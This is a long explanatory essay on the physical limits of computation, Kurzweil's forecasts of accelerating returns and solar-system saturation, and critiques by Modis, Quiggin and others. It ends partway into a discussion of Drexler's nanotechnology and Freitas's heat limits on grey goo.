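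Between 1997 and 1999, Robert Bradbury developed the idea of the "Matrioshka brain", a computer built in layers around a star and named after Russian nesting dolls. It builds on the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 proposal that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of the light. A rigid shell would be unstable, so the usual version is a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate collectors in orbit. In Bradbury's scheme, the innermost layer absorbs starlight, computes with it and radiates the waste heat outward. Each further layer is cooler and runs on the waste heat from the layer inside it, until that heat is too cold to be of much use.

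### The Sun as a power supply

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A computer erasing bits at 300 K must use at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one that captured all of the Sun's output could erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. That is about 10^21 times Kurzweil's estimate of the calculations per second performed by all human brains, although each of those calculations would normally involve many erasures.

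The computer also has to get rid of the heat. A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K this is 459 watts. To radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer surface, a shell of radius R must satisfy

4πR²σT⁴ = 3.8 × 10^26 watts

which makes R about 1.7 astronomical units, or 1.7 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. This is a little beyond the orbit of Mars. Light needs about 29 minutes to travel from one side to the other.

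For a fixed power, a colder computer needs less energy for each erasure but a much larger surface. The number of erasures per second is proportional to 1/T, while the radius is proportional to 1/T².

| Temperature | Erasures per second | Radius (astronomical units) | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10^46 | 0.15 | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
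| 100 K | 4 × 10^47 | 15 | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10^48 | 172 | 2 days |

At 30 K, the shell would be about as far from the Sun as the Voyager 1 probe has travelled since 1977.

A computer of this size cannot think both fast and as a single unit. At 300 K, sending a question to the opposite side and getting a reply takes almost an hour, during which the whole computer could erase more than 10^50 bits. Two processors a metre apart could make the same exchange in about seven billionths of a second. Fast thinking would therefore have to be local, and a thought that involved the entire shell would be far slower. Cooling the computer from 300 K to 30 K makes the problem worse, because a thousand times as many erasures take place while one signal crosses.

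The parts could still cooperate. Eighteenth-century merchants in London and New York ran joint businesses even though letters took weeks to arrive, but nobody would say they shared a mind. Bernal expected distances in space to keep compound minds separate, and distance would probably do the same within a star-sized computer. By his test of dense connections, or Vinge's test of bandwidth, such a computer would look more like many minds than one.

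In 2023 the astronomer Jason Wright published an analysis of Dyson spheres that compute at the Landauer limit. He found little or no advantage in nesting the shells, which is the main idea of the Matrioshka brain. A simplified calculation shows why. Treat each shell as an ideal heat engine, and let the starlight have temperature Ts, the inner shell T1 and the outer shell T2. The inner shell can turn a fraction 1 − T1/Ts of the energy into work, and each erasure costs an amount proportional to T1. Its number of erasures is therefore proportional to

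1/T1 − 1/Ts

Computing turns the work back into heat, so the same energy then reaches the outer shell, which performs a number proportional to

1/T2 − 1/T1

Adding the two cancels the T1 terms, so the total is exactly what the outer shell could achieve alone. Nesting would still put some processors close to the star, where delays are shorter.

Wright also concluded that the best use of a limited mass is generally to build small, hot spheres. Cooling a sphere from 300 K to 30 K allows ten times the erasures but requires ten thousand times the surface area. A builder with plenty of material might accept that, but one who had to dismantle planets to get it probably would not. Signals also take less time to cross a small, hot sphere, although its processors would have to survive the heat.

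### Computing without erasing

The solar estimate assumes that computing requires erasing information, which is not strictly true. A NOT gate erases nothing, since its input can be worked out from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps. The French computer scientist Yves Lecerf had described reversible machines a decade earlier.

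The Toffoli gate shows how an AND can be reversible. It has three inputs, X, Y and Z. It passes X and Y through unchanged and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts as 0, it ends up as "X AND Y". No information is lost, because applying the gate again restores the original three values. A long calculation built from such gates leaves behind many intermediate results. Bennett's method copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results step by step so that they don't have to be erased.

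Circuits can save energy in this way by moving electric charge gently and recovering most of it. At MIT between 1996 and 1999, Frank and his fellow students designed and tested four chips based on these ideas. One of them, Pendulum, was a 12-bit processor that used energy-recovering circuits throughout. Frank reports that the group's processors came close to fully reversible operation, limited by current leaking through switched-off transistors. More recently, the start-up Vaire Computing has built a test chip that recovers part of the energy in its circuits, but it is still a long way from a reversible processor that could compete with ordinary ones.

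Saving this energy requires computing more slowly. In circuits of this type, an operation that takes ten times as long loses roughly a tenth as much energy, until leakage becomes the main loss. Keeping the same total output would then require ten times as many circuits. Reversible computing therefore relaxes the limit on power but increases the demand for matter, so a civilisation that used it would have more reason to convert planets into computers.

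Errors also prevent a computer from avoiding erasure altogether. When it corrects a faulty bit, it has to erase the record of the error, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. If the solar computer at 300 K made one error in every ten billion operations and erased bits only when correcting errors, it could still perform up to about 10^57 operations per second, far more than if every operation erased a bit. This assumes that leakage and all other losses are negligible.

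Lloyd's laptop shows how serious the heat problem can be at the other extreme. It performs so many operations that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion. Even then, it would give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, from a surface the size of a small box. It would radiate energy equivalent to its entire mass in less than a nanosecond, so it would need new energy just as fast. Lloyd took this as a sign that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

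Today's chips are far from these limits. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor on sale in 2025, uses about 1,000 watts and performs up to about 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, according to the company's specifications. This is 2.2 × 10^-13 joules per operation, nearly 80 million times the Landauer limit for one bit at 300 K. But multiplying or adding eight-bit numbers takes hundreds of elementary steps or more, so the energy per step is probably closer to a hundred thousand times the limit.

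On Frank's 2002 trend line, ordinary chips would reach the Landauer limit in about 35 years, around 2037. To meet that date, they would now have to improve nearly threefold every year, much faster than they have been improving. Thermal noise would also stop them before they reached the limit. The chance that random heat flips a bit protected by an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so an error rate of one in ten billion requires a barrier of about 23 kT. That is 33 times the Landauer limit, and a conventional chip that discards this energy with each operation cannot get much closer to the limit.

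### Why operations are not enough for intelligence

All these limits are upper bounds. They rule out faster or larger computers but don't show that anyone can build one that comes close, just as the speed of light doesn't show that anyone can build a spacecraft that nearly reaches it. Lloyd warned that designers may never reach the limits, however ingenious they become.

Another problem is that the physicists count operations whether or not they help solve a problem. In Lloyd's calculation, any change from one distinguishable physical state to another is an operation. *Black Hole Computers* even claims that all physical systems store information "merely by existing" and process it as they change, which would mean that a rock already computes. Lloyd estimates that when two heavy nuclei collide in a particle accelerator, the collision performs about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits. He says the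 resulting plasma "computes itself", a phrase he borrows from the physicist Heinz Pagels, but he does not expect anyone to use it for word processing.

Freeman Dyson made a similar distinction about life. In Edge's *Rebooting Civilization* (2001), a collection of talks and essays, he defined a living thing as a material system that acquires, stores, processes and uses information to organise its activities. A system that only stores information is therefore not alive. A definition of intelligence should require at least as much, since a mind also has to use information for something.

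Physics offers some support for matter conversion. Lloyd notes that many physical systems are computationally universal, meaning that they can carry out any digital computation if suitably prepared. Even the electrical force between two charged particles is enough to make a logic gate. So if some program is intelligent, there is no obvious reason it should run only on neurons or silicon. But someone would still have to find the program, put the matter into the right starting state, protect it from disturbance and read out the results, and the formulas for heat, speed and memory do not help with any of these steps.

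More operations may also help less than their number suggests. For a planner that checks every possible sequence of yes-or-no decisions, each additional decision doubles the work. If every erasure counts as a calculation, the solar computer is 10^21 times as powerful as all human brains combined, but with this method it could plan only about 70 decisions further ahead than they could. A cleverer method might do far better, but the improvement would come from the method rather than the extra operations.

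## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns to saturation, 1999 to today

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary and technological progress speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Because of this law, he expects both the hardware and the methods for intelligence to arrive. His case for a solar system that computes also rests on it.

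He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information resides.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | DNA evolves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Technology evolves |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
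| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | Mostly nonbiological intelligence spreads outward |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy in general | |

In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil gave examples of how one stage speeds up the next. Evolution took billions of years to produce DNA. Once DNA could record what had worked, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion evolved in only a few tens of millions of years. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but by 2002 a designer could set a few high-level parameters and leave twelve levels of intermediate design to software.

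From there, his argument has five premises:

1. Each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next, so progress accelerates.
2. Computing continues this trend. Its power per dollar has grown exponentially through five kinds of hardware, and a sixth will take over when flat silicon chips reach their limits.
3. The brain is complex, but not too complex to reverse-engineer. Software for intelligence will therefore follow the hardware.
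4. People will merge with the resulting machines.
5. When engineers can no longer make the elements of a computer much finer, further growth will need more and more matter, until the region is saturated.

A person could accept what he says about computers and still reject the last two premises.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If we count in ten-year steps, the twentieth century contained 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), or about 20, years of progress at the 2000 rate. The twenty-first would contain 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460. These sums match the figures in Kurzweil's 2005 chapter, where he expects roughly a thousand times as much change this century as in the last.

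Kurzweil used the same reasoning to answer a Nobel laureate who thought self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. He agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he expected 20 years' worth in the next decade, 40 in the one after that, and another 40 in the first half of the third, so the machines would take only 25 calendar years.

The meaning of "a year of progress" is much less clear. Kurzweil measures the pace of progress by the time between major events. He plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic scales, and gets a nearly straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

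This line shows growth along the curve 1/(T − t), where T is the date on which someone draws the chart, rather than exponential growth. Life is about four billion years old, and in 2005 the personal computer was about thirty. In both cases, the next event came after roughly half the time that remained until the present. Events that follow this rule might have happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many of them would fit in before today.

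Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve of this type to Kurzweil's series and found that it fit almost perfectly with T at about 2029. He concluded that the pace would begin to slow around then and did not expect anything to become infinite. The fit makes Kurzweil's own data hard to reconcile with his claim that growth stays finite at every date. Kevin Kelly's related objection, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, is that a singularity will always appear to be about to happen, even after the real change has passed.

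Kurzweil replies that the trend does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists by different people show the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis collected these lists and reduced their 302 events to 28 clusters. He openly acknowledged their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class.

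Even fully independent lists could share a bias, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. An acquaintance told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook was. He conceded that this bias alone might explain the whole acceleration.

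Kurzweil's examples from technology have a similar problem. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* suggests that he may have picked the ones that fit his argument, and readers offered counterexamples such as construction costs, nuclear power and drug discovery. The Concorde went out of service without a faster successor. One reader pointed out that cars had become much safer but not much faster, so how much a technology seems to have improved depends partly on what one measures.

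Solar power shows how much this can matter. In 2011 Kurzweil predicted from the exponential growth of installed capacity that solar would power the world within sixteen years. A critic replied that the relevant measure was power per dollar for a complete system, which was improving much more slowly. Solar panels have since become far cheaper, but according to the energy think tank Ember, solar supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024.

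### Where the curve bends

Modis used the milestones to argue for the opposite conclusion. He thinks that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. The simplest kind, the logistic curve, is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Rabbits in a fenced field behave roughly like this. They multiply quickly while grass is plentiful, and more slowly as they approach the number that the field can feed.

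A logistic curve and its matching exponential differ by 15 percent when the logistic has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. Modis takes this as roughly the point where growth begins to affect society seriously, which Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve. If computing is at its knee, only about a sevenfold increase remains, or perhaps fourteenfold, whereas Kurzweil expects a factor of trillions. But Modis's calculation gives the ceiling only if growth has already begun to fall below the exponential. Before that, the same data fit a ceiling ten times higher or a trillion times higher almost equally well.

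To forecast future milestones, Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. This means that a milestone brought more change if the next one followed sooner. The big bang comes 5.5 billion years before the next milestone on his list, and the cluster that includes the transistor and nuclear energy comes 45 years before the next. His formula therefore gives the odd result that this cluster brought about 120 million times as much change as the big bang.

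He then fitted both types of curve and worked out when the milestones after the Internet should come.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit implied that milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, but nothing like that happened. In an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counted three milestones that should have appeared by 2018 and had not, and he kept 2033 as the date of the next one.

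Modis's own logistic forecast also needed revision. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, which arrived years earlier than he had forecast, and moved the next milestone to around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026) still thinks complexity may be at its historical peak and change may soon slow. Because there are so few milestones and no agreed test for what counts as one, either side can adjust the list to fit its curve.

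In his reply to Modis, published with the 2012 chapter, Kurzweil agrees that each kind of hardware follows an S-curve. When vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, transistors replaced them, and integrated circuits later replaced separate transistors. He argues that the exponential trend runs across the whole series. Modis had objected that a series of small S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Kurzweil dismisses this as irrelevant, but he also accepts that physics sets a final limit to computing, so their disagreement is about how far away that limit is.

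Kurzweil also complained that many of Modis's examples, including car accidents and US gross domestic product, have nothing to do with information technology or with his law. He was right about car accidents, but his 2005 chapter lists the size of the economy among the things that accelerate, so he was defending a narrower law than the one he had proposed.

Modis has a poor record of predicting ceilings. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor of that year, Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon, 67 times as many. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a temporary ceiling at 33 percent of the population. By 2024 about two-thirds of all people were online, according to the International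 Telecommunication Union.

Vernor Vinge, who also replied to Modis, asked whether computing and software would reach the level needed for superhuman intelligence. If they do, a later slowdown in growth hardly matters for a takeoff, but it matters a great deal for saturation, which requires computing to keep growing long after that point.

### What cheaper computing does

Kurzweil's preferred measure is calculations per second per constant dollar. In 2002 he said that it had doubled every three years at the beginning of the twentieth century and every two years in the middle, and was by then doubling in less than one year. He attributed the faster doubling to investment, since companies put more money into improving computing as it becomes more useful for its price. This feedback cannot continue indefinitely, because spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever.

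The doubling time has since become longer. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows by a factor of 256 in twenty years, compared with about a million if it doubled every year. AI developers have recovered part of the difference by using less precise numbers, which need simpler circuits, but they can reduce precision only a few times before too little remains.

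In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) doubted that even a steady trend in computing would transform everything else. He wrote that technological change outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". His copy of Kurzweil's book, for example, had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time.

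Quiggin thought the outcome depended on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If it is above one, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. Digital methods take over more and more of the economy, and those sectors start to improve as fast as computing does. If it is below one, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Ordinary growth of about 3 percent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one.

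Communications had already gone the first way. According to Quiggin, productivity growth there had been 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then jumped to about 70 percent around 1990 for anything that could be sent digitally. Books followed, and an electronic book now reaches Australia in seconds. A reader of Quiggin's review pointed out that copyright contracts, not technology, had caused the six-week delay.

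In 2005 Quiggin put the elasticity slightly above one. Modis expected it to fall, since people no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, and he predicted that computing would stop growing at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's 10^50 operations per second. So far Quiggin's estimate has held up better, at least in AI, where companies spend far more on computing than they did when each operation cost more. But overall economic growth has not sped up much. Quiggin also warned that some problems, such as weather forecasting, may follow Vinge's counterpoint to Moore's law, in which each equal step of improvement needs several times as much computing as the one before.

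### Is the brain too complex?

Kurzweil bases his third premise on the genome. In 2002 he said that it contains about 800 million bytes but is so repetitive that it compresses to about 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. A finished brain contains millions of times more information. Kurzweil thinks that the genome gives only general instructions for the wiring, that much of the detail starts out random, and that the brain then organises itself through learning, so engineers would need to copy only the principles.

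In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), the biologist PZ Myers objected that one cannot count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that this small amount of information is enough to create every operating system and computer game. Development adds information at every step, through cells' interactions with each other and with their surroundings. Kurzweil does allow for learning, but Myers has a point about the rest. A genome is short partly because the cell already has the machinery to read it.

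In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more general objection. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software, which can be obtained only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045. They argued that brain science runs into a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, so understanding gets harder as knowledge grows.

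Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. He answered Allen's argument by again pointing to the genome, which he said would be much too small to specify every circuit in the brain if each had its own design.

Allen and Greaves were right about brain science. In 2002 Kurzweil called it "rather conservative" to expect a model of how the whole brain works by 2027. In 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every region within two decades. His best example was a model by Lloyd Watts and colleagues of about 15 regions involved in hearing. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. A wiring diagram doesn't explain how a brain works, and the fly's brain has only about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

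Yet AI advanced quickly by the third way, building from scratch. Large neural networks borrow a few general ideas from the brain but copy almost none of its detail, so Kurzweil's premise about reverse engineering turned out to be largely unnecessary for his forecast of AI. He also had a good reply to people who thought software wasn't improving. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a single, favourable example, but it shows that software can improve faster than hardware.

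### The sum for the solar system

In 2007 Kurzweil put numbers on saturation. He started from his 2002 estimate for all human brains, 10^26 calculations per second, and expected machines to reach 10^35 by 2045, a billion times as many. As the limit for "cold" matter, which stays solid instead of becoming a fireball like Lloyd's laptop, he used 10^42 calculations per second per kilogram. The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun. Kurzweil used a fraction of 0.0005:

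0.0005 × 2 × 10^30 kg × 10^42 per kg = 10^69 calculations per second

The figure of 10^42 is already generous. Tyler Emerson explained in a comment on Quiggin's review that it comes from Kurzweil's analysis of a 2.2-pound rock, in which each bit changes state about 10^15 times per second. The rock would therefore have to hold about 10^27 bits, or roughly a hundred per atomic nucleus. Lloyd allowed only one bit per nucleus in his figure of 10^40 for ordinary matter.

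The fraction 0.0005 still amounts to 10^27 kilograms, over a third of the mass of all the planets. Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars together could supply only about 1 percent of that. Most of the rest would have to come from Jupiter and Saturn, which consist mainly of hydrogen and helium, poor materials for a solid computer.

Energy is a far bigger problem. If each calculation erased one bit at 300 K, the computer would need at least about 3 × 10^48 watts under the Landauer limit, almost 22 orders of magnitude more than the Sun emits. The Sun's entire output, divided among 10^27 kilograms of computer, would supply about 0.4 watts per kilogram.

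Kurzweil's book discusses reversible computing, and the figure of 10^69 calculations per second depends on it almost completely. To stay within the Sun's output at that speed, the computer could erase no more than about one bit in every 8 × 10^21 calculations. Reversible circuits also save energy by running slowly, and this computer would have to run at full speed. A generous assumption is that each calculation loses only the Landauer minimum at full speed, and proportionally less at lower speeds. Total power then falls with the square of the speed, so the computer would have to run about 90 billion times more slowly, at about 10^58 calculations per second, to stay within the Sun's output.

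Kurzweil has not kept to a single date for saturation. In a 2002 talk he said it would come "sometime in the 22nd century", and later in the same talk, within 200 years. In the 2005 chapter he gives no year. He writes only that the law will continue until nonbiological intelligence comes close to saturating its surroundings, and that by 2100 this intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. Multiplying the capacity of all human brains by that factor would give 10^50 calculations per second, far below saturation.

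The 2007 figures imply a later date. Growing from 10^35 in 2045 to 10^69 takes about 113 doublings. At one doubling a year, which Kurzweil considers conservative, growth would reach 10^69 in about 2158. At one doubling every two and a half years, it would get there in about 2327, even if machines reached 10^35 in 2045.

### A takeoff inside the curve

Kurzweil denies that the singularity involves a mathematical discontinuity, but he also describes an intelligence explosion. He asks readers to imagine 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. For them, a calendar year would be like a millennium. One of their first inventions would be a way to become even more intelligent. Once they think a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. Machines with access to their own source code could improve themselves in the same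 way.

This is Good's loop, but Kurzweil uses it to explain how the existing trend can continue, whereas Good expected it to cause a sudden departure from everything before it. Kurzweil grants that progress must eventually become too fast for unaided humans, but argues that nonbiological intelligence will have taken over the work by then. He expects enhanced people to be part of that intelligence, so in his account, takeoff happens within the merger.

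Kurzweil's dates are hard to reconcile with the loop. If an hour brings a century of progress, a day brings 2,400 years' worth, yet saturation would take more than a hundred years after 2045. The delay may arise because mining, transport and construction take time however fast the designers think. These tasks would then set the pace of growth, and we could infer little about their speed from the trend in chip prices. Or designers may run out of easy improvements. Chip designers have had much better computers and far more money in recent decades than in the 1970s, yet the price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

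### The dated forecasts

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts are the easiest to check. In 2005 he predicted that supercomputers would be powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by the end of that decade. He estimated that this would require about 10^16 calculations per second, a speed Japan's K computer reached in November 2011, only about a year later than he predicted.

Kurzweil expected devices the size of a personal computer to match the human brain's computing power by the end of the 2010s. In an earlier talk for Edge, he had set the target at 20 million billion calculations per second for a thousand dollars. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10^14 operations per second at ordinary precision and about 1.7 × 10^15 with low-precision four-bit numbers. Per dollar, it falls short of the target by a factor of about 400 at ordinary precision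 and 24 at four-bit precision. The card is already fast enough by Moravec's lower estimate of 10^14 operations per second for a brain. Whether the forecast has been met therefore depends on how much computation a brain performs, which nobody has been able to settle.

*The technology of universal intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2003) predicted efficient three-dimensional computing with carbon molecules in about twelve years, and said a one-inch tube of such circuits would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. Manufacturers have stacked memory in many layers since 2013, but they make it from silicon. The most advanced carbon-nanotube processor of 2019, built at MIT, had about 14,000 transistors, half as many as an Intel chip of 1978. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil counted stacked silicon as the start of the sixth kind of hardware, which makes the forecast much easier to meet.

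Chip components have shrunk much less than Kurzweil's forecast implied. In 2002 he said that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, which is a factor of about 31 over two decades. On a "3-nanometre" chip, neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart, roughly a seventh of the distance in 2002. The forecast looks more accurate than it is because chip generations are still named in nanometres, though the names are no longer measurements. The most advanced chips of 2002 belonged to the "130-nanometre" generation. Kurzweil's rate would reduce that figure to about 4 nanometres by 2022, when manufacturers were selling "4-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" chips.

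He also expected that in the 2020s, factories based on nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. With about three years left in the decade, neither these factories nor the self-replicating nanomachines he expected in about 2027 exist.

One of Kurzweil's medical forecasts was closer. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten years, and expected the drugs to block a gene in fat cells. Semaglutide, the first highly effective weight-loss drug of recent years, was approved for that use in the US in 2021, much earlier than Watson's date but later than Kurzweil's. It works mainly by reducing appetite.

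His best-known forecast is that by the end of 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which means convincing human judges in conversation that it is human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Kurzweil's bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a much harder test, with interviews lasting hours. Still, a forecast that many experts considered absurd in 1999 now looks reasonable.

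His overall record is weaker. In 2010 Kurzweil judged 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 correct. Ten years later the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate the predictions for 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they judged more than half false.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the six epochs. The data scientist Jon Krohn summarised them for his podcast in *The Six Epochs of Intelligence Evolution* (Krohn, 2025). He says the fifth epoch is now beginning, with brain implants for people with paralysis. In 2005, Kurzweil had placed it several decades ahead. Krohn describes the sixth epoch as one in which consciousness becomes universal, but he calls this the most speculative part of the theory and admits that he cannot yet grasp it.

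Kurzweil has kept his main dates too. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claims that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. But in a June 2024 *Guardian* interview about his new book, he spoke of a millionfold expansion by 2045. In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, he still expected people to merge with AI.

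Even a million may be too high if it refers to computing power. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia chips then in use could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, and that the total was doubling every ten months. If that rate held, the total would reach about 7 × 10^28 by 2045, which is about 700 times Kurzweil's figure for all human brains but less than a millionth of the 10^35 he forecast in 2007.

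## Machines that rebuild matter: the nanotechnology dispute, 1986 to today

Kurzweil's computer for the solar system would need about 10^27 kilograms of hardware. According to the industry association SEMI, manufacturers shipped about 12 billion square inches of silicon wafers in 2024. That is roughly 14,000 tonnes, and at that rate producing the hardware would take 7 × 10^19 years. But if annual output kept doubling, it would reach 10^27 kilograms after 66 doublings. Matter conversion therefore needs a construction method that can multiply its own capacity, as well as a design for the computer.

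In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a machine that builds objects by placing molecules one by one and could copy itself. Kurzweil's forecasts of nanobots and foglets rely on the same idea. Drexler also discussed "clanking" replicators made with ordinary technology, such as a network of robot factories, mines and generators that could build more of itself. Such a replicator would have to contain equipment for making all its own parts, and chip-making machinery is far too bulky for a small one. Drexler thought molecular replicators had an advantage here because their parts are atoms, which "come ready-made".

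### From ribosomes to factories

Drexler began with the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, so programmable machines that assemble molecules are possible. He expected engineers to design new proteins that work as machines, use them to build with tougher materials such as diamond, and then build better machines from those materials.

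Drexler's assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a molecular tape. Conveyors bring in small reactive molecules, and the arm presses each one against the right spot on the unfinished object, where a chemical reaction bonds it. Drexler later called this mechanosynthesis.

A diagram in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, shows how a tool might deposit carbon. The tool holds the carbon by a double bond and pushes it into a strained bond on the workpiece, where it attaches. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that if a reaction needs extra energy, the arm supplies it by applying force.

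The machine copies itself by building a second set of all its parts and then duplicating the tape. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one version that floats in a bath of fuel and prepared molecules and does this copying in a vacuum inside a sealed chamber.

Drexler estimated that a replicator with several arms and a simple mechanical computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. To be safe, he assumed a billion. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules per second, so he assumed the machine could place a million atoms per second. At that rate, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium.

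One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion. If the atoms are about as heavy as carbon, these machines together would weigh about a milligram. The growing population would weigh a tonne after 18 hours and as much as the Earth after 38, but Drexler pointed out that the machines would run out of chemicals long before that.

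Building a large product one layer at a time would also be slow. Drexler imagined a sheet of assemblers in which each arm covers an area of 100 by 100 atoms. At a million atoms per second, each arm completes 100 layers per second, so a slab one metre thick would take more than a year. Faster arms would produce enough heat to damage the machinery. He suggested making small blocks in many places at once and having larger machines join them.

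His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) develops this into a desktop factory. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler explains that if robots build a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, only ten levels separate the car from molecules. Such a factory would make more factories on command and contain no free-roaming robots. It would need carefully prepared ingredients, which makes it safer but less suitable for matter conversion, where the raw material is rock.

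### Energy, elements and heat

Drexler also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might consume the biosphere within days, a danger that became known as "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out how quickly this could happen.

He started with a replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in about 100 seconds. With no other limits, its descendants could take all the carbon out of living things in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. Wind would need more than three weeks to carry them to the far side of the Earth, but someone could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places.

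Heat is a much stricter limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product by methods engineers could readily envisage would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. If the replicators worked too fast, they would boil the water in the organisms they were consuming. The table gives the shortest possible time for the final doubling, in which the replicators consume the second half of the biosphere. Freitas's simple model ignores the greenhouse effect and starts from an average temperature of about 8 °C.

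| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
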